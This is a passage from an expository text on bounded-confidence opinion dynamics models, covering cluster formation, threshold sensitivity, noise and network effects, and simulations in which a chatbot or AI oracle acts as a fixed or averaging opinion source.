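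The process always stops after a finite number of rounds. Once everyone in an isolated group is within ε of everyone else in it, they all compute the same average and hold the same opinion in the next round. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (Kurz, 2025) gives the best known limits. A group of n people needs fewer than 4n(n²+1) rounds, whatever their starting opinions and threshold, and in the slowest known examples the time grows with the square of n. For six people the upper limit is 888 rounds, while the six people in the example above needed only six rounds, so the limit is of little use for predicting how long a real group would take.

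Kurz also proves that, for any given starting opinions, the possible thresholds fall into a finite number of intervals, and that all thresholds within an interval produce the same sequence of opinions. For the six people, every threshold from 0.2 to just under 0.22 produces the table above. At 0.22, C begins to hear A a round earlier and the group also splits a round earlier. The two camps settle further apart, at 0.313 and 0.687, even though everyone is slightly more open to other opinions.

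When the process stops, any two people either agree exactly or are more than ε apart, as Song, Fontan and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence*. Distances in simulations tend to be larger than this minimum. In the six-person example, the camps are 1.66ε apart. *On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity (Extended version)* (2008) tries to explain these larger distances by analyzing which final states are stable, and derives larger minimum distances for those states.

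### The 2002 simulations

Real opinions are not evenly spaced, so Hegselmann and Krause gave 625 simulated people random starting opinions, drawn uniformly from the whole scale. They ran the model on this same starting population with three values of the threshold ε. At ε = 0.01, 38 different opinions remained. At 0.15 the population ended in two camps, and at 0.25 it reached consensus. All three runs settled in fewer than 15 rounds.

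Hegselmann and Krause then tried 40 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.40, with 50 random starting populations for each. At the lowest thresholds, some people remained in every part of the scale. As the threshold rose, two peaks grew to the left and right of the centre and moved closer together. At around 0.25, a single central peak abruptly replaced them. They summarised this as a passage from fragmentation through polarisation to consensus. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023), Hegselmann conceded that the passage is far less smooth than they had thought.

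Random starting opinions also cause splits. By chance, some stretches of the scale hold more people than others, and people nearby move toward these denser stretches from the first round. Gaps can therefore open deep inside the distribution before the ends have moved inward.

The no-AI baseline therefore depends heavily on the threshold. A researcher who does not know people's thresholds to within 0.1 cannot predict whether they will split into two camps or reach consensus.

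### How many clusters the Deffuant model leaves

Clusters form in the Deffuant model for a related reason. For small thresholds, Weisbuch and colleagues describe the density of opinion ρ(x), the concentration of people at each point of the scale, with the equation

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = -\frac{\varepsilon^3}{2}\,\mu(1-\mu)\,\frac{\partial^2(\rho^2)}{\partial x^2}$$

The minus sign in this equation makes people move from less common opinions toward more common ones. This is the reverse of the heat equation, in which heat flows from hot places to cold ones until the temperature is even. Any small bump in the distribution therefore grows as the opinions beside it lose people, until only narrow peaks remain, too far apart for their members to influence each other.

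In simulations by Weisbuch and colleagues, opinions formed one large cluster at the average starting opinion when the threshold ε was above roughly 0.3. Below that, the number of large clusters was about 1/(2ε), rounded down, which gives two clusters at ε = 0.2, five at 0.1 and ten at 0.05.

Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, roughly derive the maximum number of opinion peaks. A peak attracts people up to a distance of about ε on either side, so neighbouring peaks should be at least 2ε apart, and the outermost peaks at least ε from the ends of the scale. Then p peaks need at least 2ε(p − 1) between them and 2ε at the ends, a total of 2εp. The scale has length 1, so it has room for at most 1/(2ε) peaks. The argument ignores the order in which people meet, and near the thresholds where the predicted whole number of peaks changes, different runs with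 the same threshold give different counts.

The same threshold leaves more clusters in the Deffuant model than in the Hegselmann-Krause model. *The charm of independent voters* (2025) reports a run with 1,000 people, a threshold of 0.15 and a step size of 0.2 that ended in three clusters. Hegselmann and Krause's population formed two clusters at that threshold. Lorenz calculated that, in very large populations with evenly spread starting opinions, a central majority forms from a threshold of about 0.19 in the Hegselmann-Krause model, but only from about 0.27 in the Deffuant model.

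If the same six people start at the same positions with the same threshold but meet in random pairs (counting a distance of exactly 0.2 as close enough), the outcome depends on the order of the meetings. If C and D meet first, they move towards each other and permanently out of reach of B and E. A and B can still pair up, as can E and F, so with μ = 0.5 the group ends in three clusters, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If B and C meet first, A is left alone at 0 and the group ends in four clusters. Over all possible orders of meetings, the group ends in three clusters with probability 7/15 and four with probability 8/15, and never in two. The final standard deviation is 0.327 with three clusters and 0.332 with four, barely below the starting value of 0.342 and twice as large as under simultaneous averaging.

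Spacing people exactly one threshold apart exaggerates the difference, because any movement then breaks a link. In a large population there are usually others close by who keep people connected. Still, to establish a baseline, a researcher needs to know both people's thresholds and how many views they take in before they change their own. Timing seems to matter less. Hegselmann and Krause tried updating people one after another in random order, still averaging over everyone in reach, and the only difference they found was that extreme opinions had a slightly better chance of surviving.

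### Stragglers and the step size

The 1/(2ε) rule counts only large clusters. Deffuant and colleagues also saw small groups near 0 and 1, which held a few per cent of the population, but did not count them. Someone who starts at 0.02 and meets nobody for a while may find that everyone else has moved towards the centre and out of reach. Lorenz's calculation shows that small groups at the ends appear even in an infinitely large population, so chance is only part of the explanation. They disappear completely only when the threshold is at least 0.5. Lorenz found no such groups in the Hegselmann-Krause model.

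"Consensus" in the Deffuant model can therefore mean a large majority with a few holdouts. An AI system that won over the holdouts would narrow the range of views, but a researcher who ignored small groups would see no change.

Deffuant and colleagues concluded that the step size μ mainly affects how long the process takes, but it also affects which cluster each person joins. With μ = 0.5, people who started about midway between two future clusters could join either, depending on whom they happened to meet. With μ = 0.05, they had many more meetings before their opinions changed much, and nearly always joined the nearer cluster. Lorenz cites simulations in which smaller steps also shrank the small groups left outside the main clusters, and Starnini and colleagues report that very small values of μ can alter the final distribution of opinions. It is therefore safer to estimate μ than to assume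 it only sets the speed.

The Deffuant process also converges, but usually not in finite time. When μ is below 0.5, a meeting never fully closes the gap between two people's opinions, so the members of a cluster keep getting closer without reaching the same opinion.

### Thresholds that differ by direction

People may be more open to views on one side of them than on the other. Hegselmann and Krause model this with two thresholds, ε_l for opinions below a person's own and ε_r for opinions above it. Suppose ε_l = 0.1 and ε_r = 0.3, and two people are at 0.4 and 0.6. The person at 0.4 hears the other and moves to 0.5, while the person at 0.6 hears nobody and stays. Hegselmann and Krause call this a one-sided split, which, unlike an ordinary split, can close. The two people are now 0.1 apart, so each hears the other and both move to 0.55. Their average has risen from 0.5 to 0.55 because only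 the lower person moved in the first step.

In a larger group these shifts accumulate. If the six people keep their threshold of 0.2 for higher opinions but reduce it to 0.1 for lower opinions, they no longer split. F stays at 1 in the first round while the other five move up, and the people below keep following those above. After ten rounds all six agree on 0.917, close to one end of the scale, even though they are less open than before.

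Compared with equal thresholds, the changed thresholds reduce the final standard deviation from 0.166 to zero, but people also end up, on average, 0.417 further along the scale. Measuring only the spread would miss this shift. An AI system that made people slightly more dismissive of views on one side could have the same kind of effect without arguing for any position.

In simulations with 625 random starting opinions, the final average also moves in the favoured direction, most strongly when people have very little confidence in the other direction. At intermediate thresholds, the population forms camps of unequal size, usually with the larger one nearer the favoured end.

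The direction can also depend on the opinion. People on the left often listen more to others on the left, and people on the right to others on the right. Hegselmann and Krause fix the total width of the interval a person listens to, w, and divide it according to the person's opinion x and a bias m between 0 and 1:

$$\varepsilon_r = w\left(mx + \frac{1-m}{2}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_l = w - \varepsilon_r$$

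When the bias m is 0, a person's left and right thresholds are equal, and the people at the ends always move inward. With m = 0.5 and w = 0.4, a person at 0.6 has a threshold of 0.22 to the right and 0.18 to the left. This bias weakens the inward pull on people near the ends, who hardly hear anyone closer to the centre. At w = 0.6, the population reaches consensus when m = 0 but splits into two camps when m exceeds about 0.4. The camps form closer to the ends as m grows, and at w = 0.2 and the maximum bias they sit at 0 and 1.

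### Thresholds that differ between people

Thresholds can also vary from person to person. Weisbuch and colleagues ran the Deffuant model with 192 people with a threshold of 0.2 and eight with a threshold of 0.4. At first two large clusters formed, near 0.35 and 0.75, just as they would have without the eight. But the eight stayed in the middle and kept talking to both clusters, which each shifted slightly towards them. After about 12,000 meetings the clusters came within 0.2 of each other and merged. Anyone who had stopped the simulation early would have seen polarisation, even though the population was moving towards consensus.

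With unequal thresholds, the Hegselmann-Krause process is also no longer guaranteed to stop. *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, October 2026) gives an example of six people whose opinions cycle forever, although simulations had long suggested that opinions would at least settle down. It builds on *Non-freezing of the proximity digraph* (Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin, October 2026), which disproved two related conjectures and a published theorem.

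Two of the six people start at 0 and 1, with thresholds so small that they never move. Two more start at about 0.14 and 0.86 with thresholds of 0.25, and the last two start at 0.4 and 0.6 with thresholds of 0.59. The person at 0.14 hears only the one at 0 and drifts towards them. The person at 0.86 drifts towards 1 in the same way, until the person at 0.4 can no longer hear them and drops to about 0.25. The person near 0 can now hear the one at 0.25 and climbs back up. The same happens in mirror image on the other side, so the person near 1 moves back within range of the one at 0.25, who returns to 0.4. After ten rounds everyone is back where they began.

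The arrangement is contrived, and nobody has shown that such cycles are common. Still, their existence means that a rise and fall in spread does not by itself prove an outside influence. *Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (2024) proves that opinions in the Deffuant model, by contrast, settle with probability one even when thresholds differ.

When two people have different thresholds, one can influence the other without being influenced in return. In *Persuasion dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and Amblard used a version of the Deffuant model where people who meet also adjust their thresholds. They placed one person at 0.99, near the edge of the opinion scale, in a population of 900, with a threshold of 0.001 that made that person almost impossible to influence. When the others started with thresholds above about 0.5, they all ended at 0.99, although without that person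 such wide thresholds would have guaranteed consensus at the average opinion. When the others started with thresholds between 0.27 and 0.37, they gathered near the centre.

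## How the predictions change with the threshold, the starting opinions and noise

When a no-AI baseline comes from a model, any error in the model's forecast becomes an error in the effect attributed to the AI system. Hegselmann and Krause's 2002 simulations suggested that as people become more open to other views, the number of camps falls until only one is left. This rule holds roughly, but it has large exceptions.

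### More openness, less agreement

Suppose eight people follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule. Five start at 0, and the others at 0.1, 0.55 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the person at 0.55 at first hears only the people at 0.1 and 1. Their opinions are equally far from 0.55, so the person stays in the middle while the others move closer together. All eight agree on 0.17 after four rounds.

With a threshold of 0.55, the person in the middle also hears the five people at 0 and drops to 0.21 in the first round. The person at 1 moves only to 0.775. The two are now 0.57 apart, which is beyond the threshold, and they never influence each other again. Seven people end at 0.11 and one at 0.775. The final standard deviation is 0.22, compared with zero at the lower threshold, even though everyone is more open.

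Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, found a similar reversal in very large populations with evenly spread opinions. Lorenz tracked the share of the population at each of about 1,000 positions instead of simulating individuals. As the threshold fell from 0.3, consensus lasted until about 0.19, where the population split into two large clusters and a small central one. Between 0.174 and 0.152, consensus returned at some thresholds and three clusters formed at others, in no clear order. Just below 0.152, there were always three clusters.

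Consensus returns because tiny groups between the large blocks very slowly draw them together. After eight rounds there are three large blocks, with a tiny group in each of the two gaps. Each tiny group is close enough in opinion to influence the blocks on both sides. Anyone who stopped the simulation then would wrongly report three stable camps. The result also depends on the number of people, as Lorenz saw consensus return with 1,001 evenly spaced people but not with 101.

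In correcting the 2002 paper, Hegselmann called these transitions "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". (Non-monotonic means that the outcome does not always change in the same direction as the threshold rises.)

It is unclear how much of this would appear in a real population. *A rigorous formulation of and partial results on Lorenz's "consensus strikes back" phenomenon* (Wedin, 2021) proved part of the pattern and showed that the results on consensus carry over from evenly spaced opinions to random ones drawn uniformly from the scale. But *Complex Transitions of the Bounded Confidence Model* (Deffuant, 2024) repeated Lorenz's calculation after changing the starting share at each central position by at most one part in a thousand. Between thresholds of about 0.15 and 0.175, the population now usually ended in two unequal camps or in three clusters. Between about 0.191 and 0.198, the result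 depended on whether the grid of positions had an odd or even number of points. The Deffuant model was not sensitive to either the small changes in starting shares or the odd or even number of points.

Deffuant warns that the grid introduces errors into the Hegselmann-Krause model, so some of this may be an artefact. I still would not trust any forecast of the number of clusters for thresholds between 0.15 and 0.2.

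### The exact values that matter

An ε-switch is a threshold value at which the process changes. Hegselmann devised a procedure that finds every switch for a given set of starting opinions. *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (Molignini, 2025) sets it out formally. The lowest switch is the smallest distance between two different starting opinions, because at any lower threshold nobody hears anyone who disagrees with them. The procedure then runs the model at that threshold and records, in every round, the distances between people who do not hear each other. The smallest of these distances is the next switch, and the procedure repeats with that value as the threshold.

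Molignini and Kurz independently proved that the list of switches is always finite. For the six people who start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the list has eleven entries: 0.2, 0.219, 0.25, 0.3, 0.35, 0.369, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 (two of them rounded). The table shows what happens between them.

| Threshold | Final opinions | Final standard deviation | Standard deviation after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
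| Below 0.2 | Nobody moves | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| 0.2 to 0.219 | 0.334 and 0.666 | 0.166 | 0.261 |
| 0.219 to 0.25 | 0.313 and 0.687 | 0.187 | 0.261 |
| 0.25 to 0.3 | 0.289 and 0.711 | 0.211 | 0.261 |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 0.264 and 0.736 | 0.236 | 0.240 |
| 0.35 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.4 and above | 0.5 | 0 | 0.080 or less |

When the threshold is between 0.2 and 0.35, raising it leaves the two camps further apart, because people near the ends reach those in the middle sooner and pull them away from the centre. The final spread is highest just below 0.35 and drops to zero at 0.35.

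Molignini also proved that the process runs identically for thresholds on either side of a switch until the round in which two opinions differ by exactly the switch value. For example, each of the six people holds the same opinion at a threshold of 0.2 as at 0.22 for the first three rounds. A researcher who had watched only those rounds could not tell which of the two thresholds was correct.

Finding the switches requires exact arithmetic. Computers normally store numbers in binary, where 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 have no exact form, just as 1/3 has none in decimals. The computer rounds them, so 0.8 − 0.6 comes out just above the threshold. As a result, a simple program that adds the opinions from lowest to highest splits the six people into three pairs, at 0.15, 0.45 and 0.9. The standard deviation of their opinions is then 0.308, almost twice the correct value of 0.166.

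Such errors matter when a distance equals the threshold exactly or very nearly. That happens easily with survey data, since answers on a card from 0 to 10 always differ by whole numbers. Hegselmann avoids rounding by calculating with fractions of whole numbers of any length, which is slower. Checking for symmetry is a quick way to catch some of the errors, because opinions that start out symmetric must stay symmetric. The lopsided patches in Lorenz's diagram for 1,001 people are therefore signs of numerical errors.

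Exact arithmetic cannot correct for inexact data. Kurz considers four people spaced about one unit apart, with a threshold of about one unit, each value known only to within a tenth of a unit. The group could end up with anywhere from one to four clusters. Kurz adds that larger groups or more precise measurements narrow the possibilities.

### A threshold needs a scale

Molignini proved that multiplying all opinions and the threshold by the same positive number, then adding the same constant to every opinion, does not change the number of clusters, rounds or switches. A threshold of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 is therefore equivalent to 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and to 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

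Whether a threshold of 0.4 leads to consensus depends on the range of the opinion scale. In the Hegselmann-Krause model with evenly spread opinions, it produces consensus on a scale from 0 to 1 but many separate groups on a scale from 0 to 10.

Lorenz points out that the outcome depends on the threshold divided by the range of starting opinions. If everyone starts between 0.3 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.1 is a quarter of the range, and evenly spread opinions will merge. The same threshold leaves several camps if opinions fill the whole scale. People who are equally open-minded on two questions can therefore agree on one and divide on the other because they started closer together on the first.

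The result applies only when the opinion scale is stretched uniformly. A five-point survey treats the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", although respondents may feel that the second is much larger. Recoding the answers to reflect this would change which respondents are close enough to influence each other, and could change the forecast. Molignini leaves open which uneven transformations preserve the outcome.

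### Leaky thresholds and random changes

In the standard models, a split is permanent because people on each side ignore opinions beyond their threshold. *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models* (Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz, 2016) relaxes this rule slightly by giving each person in a Hegselmann-Krause population of 1,000 a probability of 0.001 per round of taking account of any given person beyond the threshold. The population then reaches consensus even with very narrow thresholds.

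Because of these exceptions, someone with nearly 1,000 people out of reach will heed about one of them every round, but this brings separate camps together slowly. If two equal camps are 0.5 apart and the threshold is 0.2, the gap shrinks by about 0.2% per round, so the camps need roughly 460 rounds to come within reach of each other. If a round represents a week, that is almost nine years.

A soft threshold has a similar effect. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues made the probability that one person influences another fall smoothly as their opinions grew further apart, reaching zero only at opposite ends of the scale. Everyone eventually agreed, which fits Abelson's finding that weak influence only delays agreement. But when the probability fell steeply, agreement took about 30,000 rounds on average.

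Lasting clusters came back when people sometimes changed their minds for unrelated reasons. When each person had a 10% chance per round of switching to a random opinion anywhere on the scale, clusters formed and persisted as long as the leaky threshold was narrow enough. They formed even when everyone started at 0.5. When the chance was 50%, the clusters dissolved. The results were much the same in the Deffuant model.

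Random replacement is a reasonable model of an organisation where newcomers replace people who leave. Small random nudges are more realistic for someone whose mood shifts slightly from day to day, and Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues report that these have the opposite effect, making whole clusters drift until they meet and merge. Adding noise can therefore preserve division or end it, so researchers who include noise in a baseline should specify which kind and why.

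### Unequal thresholds and repulsion

*Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds* (Li, Luo and Porter, 2023) reviews research showing that a mixture of open-minded and closed-minded people is more likely to reach consensus than a population with equal thresholds. With random outside influences, such as the media, unequal thresholds can instead leave larger differences. *The bridges to consensus* (Schawe, Fontaine and Hernández, 2021) describes earlier simulations in which very closed-minded and moderately open-minded people slowly reached consensus together. Adding people more open-minded than either group sped up the process but destroyed the consensus.

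Thresholds may also change with experience. In Li and colleagues' model, each pair of acquaintances has its own threshold, which rises when they influence each other and falls when they meet without doing so. Compared with fixed-threshold models, this model tended to end with fewer large clusters of opinion but took longer to settle. Some acquaintances ended with the same opinion even though they no longer listened to each other.

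All these variants assume that people's opinions either move closer together or stay the same. Liu, Mäs and colleagues (2023), in *Job Done?*, added repulsion, so that people with a negative relationship move further apart if they disagree too much. Either strengthening the pull between friends or weakening the repulsion could then make the population more divided, while more negative relationships sometimes made it less divided. The simulations are highly stylised and show only that these counterintuitive effects are possible. But if repulsion is common, a system that makes like-minded users agree more readily could widen the gap between camps.

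### Who can talk to whom

In the standard models, everyone can meet everyone else, but real people know only a few others. Schawe and colleagues simulated the Hegselmann-Krause model on several kinds of network to find the threshold above which one large cluster dominates. This threshold was about 0.193 when everyone was connected. On a square grid, it fell to 0.175 when each person had four neighbours, 0.080 with 12 and 0.055 with 20. On random networks where people had ten contacts on average, it appeared to approach zero as the population grew.

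Fewer contacts make agreement easier because a chain of people with intermediate opinions can link two distant camps. Someone at the end of the chain may know only one member of the nearest camp, whose opinion counts no more than that of the next person in the chain. If everyone were connected, the person at the end would hear the whole camp at once and quickly join it, just as the five people at 0 pulled away the person at 0.55. In the Deffuant model, people hear only one person at a time, so such chains do not hold. Random networks still lowered that model's consensus threshold, but not to zero.

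These agreements take a long time to form. One grid of 16,384 people with a threshold of 0.15 took 4,899 rounds to settle, ending with 89% of people in one cluster. Schawe and colleagues acknowledge that real societies may change too fast to reach such agreement, and that algorithms that choose what people see may cut the connections the process depends on.

The threshold needed for consensus also depends on how consensus is measured. In 2005 Santo Fortunato concluded that sparse networks make consensus harder, raising the required threshold to 0.5. Fortunato counted only runs in which everybody agreed, and a few poorly connected people near the ends of the scale are enough to prevent that. Schawe and colleagues confirmed the finding for unanimity, but they measured the size of the largest cluster. On a grid where each person has 12 neighbours, that cluster already held more than 99% of people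 at a threshold of 0.3.

### Which predictions survive

The most robust prediction is that the range of opinions cannot grow as long as people only average what they hear. This holds with unequal, soft or leaky thresholds and on any network. It fails if the model includes repulsion or random replacement of opinions. If researchers observe the range widening, they have evidence of some process other than averaging, though not necessarily one involving AI.

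In populations where everyone can meet, narrow thresholds still tend to leave more clusters than wide ones when the starting opinions change or noise is added, at least for a limited time. The exact number of clusters does change, and widening the threshold does not always bring people closer. The prediction of permanent division is even less robust, because a small amount of influence from opinions beyond the threshold eventually ends the division unless something keeps creating new differences.

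Forecasts over a short, fixed period are more reliable than forecasts of the final state. For the six people in the table, any threshold from 0.2 to just under 0.4 gives a standard deviation between 0.240 and 0.261 after two rounds, while the final value ranges from 0 to 0.236. A researcher who knew only that the threshold was in this range could predict the spread of opinions after two rounds without AI quite accurately, but not whether the group would end in consensus.

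## Models that add an AI source to the exchange of opinions

Six people whose opinions start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with a confidence threshold of 0.2, end in two groups, and the standard deviation of their opinions is 0.166. Suppose they also consult a chatbot that always takes the middle position, 0.5. The chatbot can leave them further apart than they would be without it, or bring them all to 0.5, depending on how they treat answers far from their own views.

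The chatbot is a filtered source if people treat it as they would an acquaintance, taking its position into account only when it lies within ε of their own. It is an unfiltered source if they give its answer some weight however distant it is. Both are plausible, since someone who asks a chatbot a question has chosen to read the answer but may still dismiss it.

### Six people and a moderate chatbot

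In the first case, the source is filtered, and anyone within reach of it includes its opinion in their average with the same weight as a person's. In the first round only C and D, at 0.4 and 0.6, are close enough. C averages 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and moves to 0.425, whereas without the chatbot C would have stayed at 0.4. B is still at 0.2, which is now 0.225 from C, so B and C stop influencing each other. The same happens to D and E. In the second round A and B meet at 0.15, C and D at 0.5, and E and F at 0.85. Nobody moves again, and the final standard deviation is 0.286.

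With an unfiltered source at position s, everyone gives it a fixed weight β and divides the rest equally among the people within their threshold:

$$x_i(t+1) = \beta s + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in I_i(t)} x_j(t)$$

With s = 0.5 and β = 0.1, all six agree on 0.5 after seven rounds. C still comes within reach of A, which split the group when there was no AI. But by then the chatbot has drawn everyone so far inwards that C and D end that round only 0.180 apart, close enough to keep the group connected.

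| Round | Standard deviation without AI | With a filtered source at 0.5 | With an unfiltered source at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.292 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 0.261 | 0.286 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.286 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 0.286 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.169 | 0.286 | 0.097 |
| 6 | 0.166 | 0.286 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 0.166 | 0.286 | 0 |

Compared with the no-AI baseline, the same moderate answers raise the final standard deviation by 0.120 when the source is filtered and lower it by 0.166 when it is not. The difference comes from the filter, not the weight. If C and D give the filtered source a weight of exactly 0.1, the group still ends in three clusters at the same places. After one round, the filtered source has narrowed opinion very slightly, so a researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that it reduces the spread of views.

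An unfiltered source with a fixed position always produces agreement eventually, because the distance between the source and the person furthest from it shrinks by at least the share β in every round, whatever the threshold. Agreement is slow when the weight is small. With β = 0.01, the six people first split into two camps as before, and the source does not bring them back together until round 52. After ten rounds the standard deviation is 0.150, not far below the baseline of 0.166.

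The filtered result is much less general, because each of the six people is exactly one threshold from the next, so any pull on C breaks the link to B. The next table gives the final standard deviation for a slightly wider threshold, and for a filtered source that takes the most extreme position instead of the middle one.

| Threshold | No AI | Filtered source at 0.5 | Filtered source at 1 | Unfiltered source |
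|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.166 | 0.286 | 0.321 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.355 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.25, B can follow C towards the middle, and the moderate source unites a group that would otherwise have split. The source's effect changes at a threshold of 0.225. A moderate filtered source can therefore widen the range of opinions, but it won't necessarily do so. The source at 1 widens the range at both thresholds because it keeps the people near it at the end of the scale, where they no longer exchange opinions with everyone else.

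### Sources with a fixed position

The filtered source is a special case of an older model that has nothing to do with AI. Hegselmann, in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (2014), wanted to know how a small group with an extreme and unshakeable view affects everybody else. The radicals all hold the opinion R and have a threshold of zero, so they never move. The others follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule and count the radicals when R is within reach:

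$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{mR + \sum_{j \in I_i(t)} x_j(t)}{m + |I_i(t)|} \quad \text{if } |R - x_i(t)| \le \varepsilon$$

Here m is the number of radicals, and the sum runs over the ordinary people within reach. Hegselmann points out that m radicals have the same effect as one charismatic leader whom people count m times. Hegselmann and Krause developed the idea in 2015 in *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders, and other constant signals*. An AI system that gives everyone the same answer is also a constant signal. For such a system, m could stand for the authority people grant it or the number of automated accounts that repeat its position.

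Adding radicals can reduce the number of people who adopt their view. Suppose the six people have a threshold of 0.4 and the source is at 0.9. If they count the source once, D, E and F drift upwards slowly enough to keep hearing A, B and C, and all six end at 0.9. If they count it twenty times, D jumps from 0.6 to 0.84 in the first round, and C, at 0.4, can no longer hear D. Three people then end at 0.3 and three at 0.9, so the standard deviation is 0.3 instead of zero.

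Hegselmann found both kinds of reversal when he ran every combination of 50 thresholds and 1 to 50 radicals, with a source at 0.9 and 50 people whose opinions started evenly spaced. At some thresholds, adding radicals steadily reduced the number of people who joined them. At others, a few radicals converted nobody, a larger number converted everyone, and an even larger number converted fewer people. He ran each combination only once, always with the same starting opinions, and warns that such regular spacing may hide the effects of chance. He had also not checked whether the number of radicals matters in itself or only in proportion to everyone else.

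In a second version, people average each other's thresholds as well as their opinions. Someone with a threshold of 0.2 who listens to one equally open person and one radical ends the round with a threshold of about 0.13. Contact with the radicals makes people less open-minded, so the initial threshold must be much wider for everyone to join them. An AI source could similarly weaken its own influence on people's opinions by narrowing their thresholds.

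Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, added two stubborn groups, whose opinions never change, to the Hegselmann-Krause model and found that such groups often moderate a society instead of polarising it. In many cases the most successful group was of intermediate size and held an opinion that was neither very extreme nor very central. Small changes in the parameters could move all the ordinary people from one group to the other, so it is risky to predict which of two chatbots favouring different answers would win.

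*Macroscopic Noisy Bounded Confidence Models with Distributed Radical Opinions* (2019) states that the range of opinions never grows in a population without radicals. This rule can fail when a fixed source lies outside the current range. For example, suppose two people are at 0.5 and 0.7, the threshold is 0.15, and a filtered source is at 0.8. The person at 0.7 moves to 0.8 and the other stays at 0.5, so the range grows from 0.2 to 0.3.

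### An oracle that averages opinions

Chatbots learn from what people have written, so their position may depend on the population's. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, models this with an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. It has no knowledge of its own and reports the average opinion of the previous round:

$$O(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} x_j(t-1)$$

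$$x_i(t+1) = \beta\, O(t) + (1-\beta)\Big[\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in I_i(t)} x_j(t)\Big]$$

A person gives the oracle the weight β. The term with θ, the true answer, represents a person's own evidence, which they give the weight α. For people without evidence of their own, α is zero.

Rodrigo simulated 500 people with random starting opinions, using thresholds from 0.02 to 0.16 and weights from 0.01 to 0.32, with five runs for each combination. An unfiltered oracle with no access to the truth brought everyone to about 0.5 at every threshold and weight, even where people on their own would have formed many clusters. When people consulted the oracle only if its answer fell within their threshold, the clusters mostly survived, though a few runs with a wide threshold and a low weight also ended in complete agreement. Rodrigo suggests that a weak pull moves people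 slowly enough for each group to gather more of them on the way, which resembles the weak constant signal that kept D in touch with C.

The agreement under an unfiltered oracle follows from the equation. Everyone adds the same quantity βO(t), so it cancels out of the difference between any two people's opinions, and the rest of that difference is multiplied by 1 − β. The range of opinions therefore shrinks by at least a fraction β each round. At β = 0.01, it at least halves every 69 rounds. The simulations produce agreement because they assume that everybody always listens to the same source, so they provide no independent evidence that chatbots unite people.

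An averaging oracle and a fixed source at 0.5 have identical effects on the six people, because the group is symmetric and its average stays at 0.5. Their effects would differ in a lopsided population. If the average starts at 0.3, an unfiltered oracle brings everyone together near 0.3, while a fixed source moves everyone to 0.5. The standard deviation falls to zero in both cases, but the fixed source shifts the average opinion much further.

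Rodrigo then set the truth at 0.8. When everyone has some evidence, everyone eventually reaches 0.8, with or without the oracle. An unfiltered oracle can slow this down, although he had expected it to speed things up. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.32, people quickly agree on the oracle's answer and then move slowly towards the truth together. According to the equations, once people agree with each other, their distance from the truth halves every 69 rounds without the oracle and about every 134 rounds with it, because the oracle keeps repeating the previous round's less accurate average.

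The oracle helps when few people have evidence. Without it, people who trust their evidence strongly move to 0.8 so fast that they leave the others behind, as Hegselmann and Krause had already found in 2006. If everyone gives enough weight to an unfiltered oracle, all 500 people reach the truth even when only 5% have any evidence. Those 5% raise the average that the oracle reports, the others move towards it, and this can stop only when the two groups agree.

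People were about equally accurate whether the oracle averaged everyone's opinions or only those of people with evidence, which is roughly like training a model on expert texts. When it averaged only the informed people, the oracle's own answer always reached 0.8. But when only 5% of people consulted it, and only if its answer was close to their own, the population stayed strongly divided even though the oracle was right, so testing a chatbot's accuracy isn't enough without also finding out who listens to it.

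### Non-users, partial users and full users

In practice some people never use a chatbot and others rely on it heavily. Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*, divide a population of 100 into three types. Non-users listen only to people within their threshold. Partial users also listen to a language model if its position is within their threshold, so for them it is a filtered source. Full users adopt the model's position outright and ignore everyone else. The rule for a partial user with the model in reach is

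$$x_j(t+1) = q_j\, x_j(t) + (1-q_j)\,\frac{\sum_{i \in I_j(t)} a_i\, x_i(t) + s}{\sum_{i \in I_j(t)} a_i + 1}$$

where q_j is the person's stubbornness, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a_i is the authority of person i, which depends on how many contacts they have. The model's position s never changes, and its authority is 1, the most that any person can have. Random events also disturb some people's opinions in each round.

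Opinions in this study run from −1 to 1, so its standard deviations and thresholds are twice as large as they would be on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues tried 11 thresholds, 11 positions for the model and every mixture of the three types in steps of 10%. They ran each of the 7,986 combinations 100 times.

Their best-known result is that opinion is 38.6% more diverse when everyone is a partial user of a language model than when nobody uses one (mean standard deviations of 0.370 and 0.267). If everyone is a full user, the standard deviation is zero.

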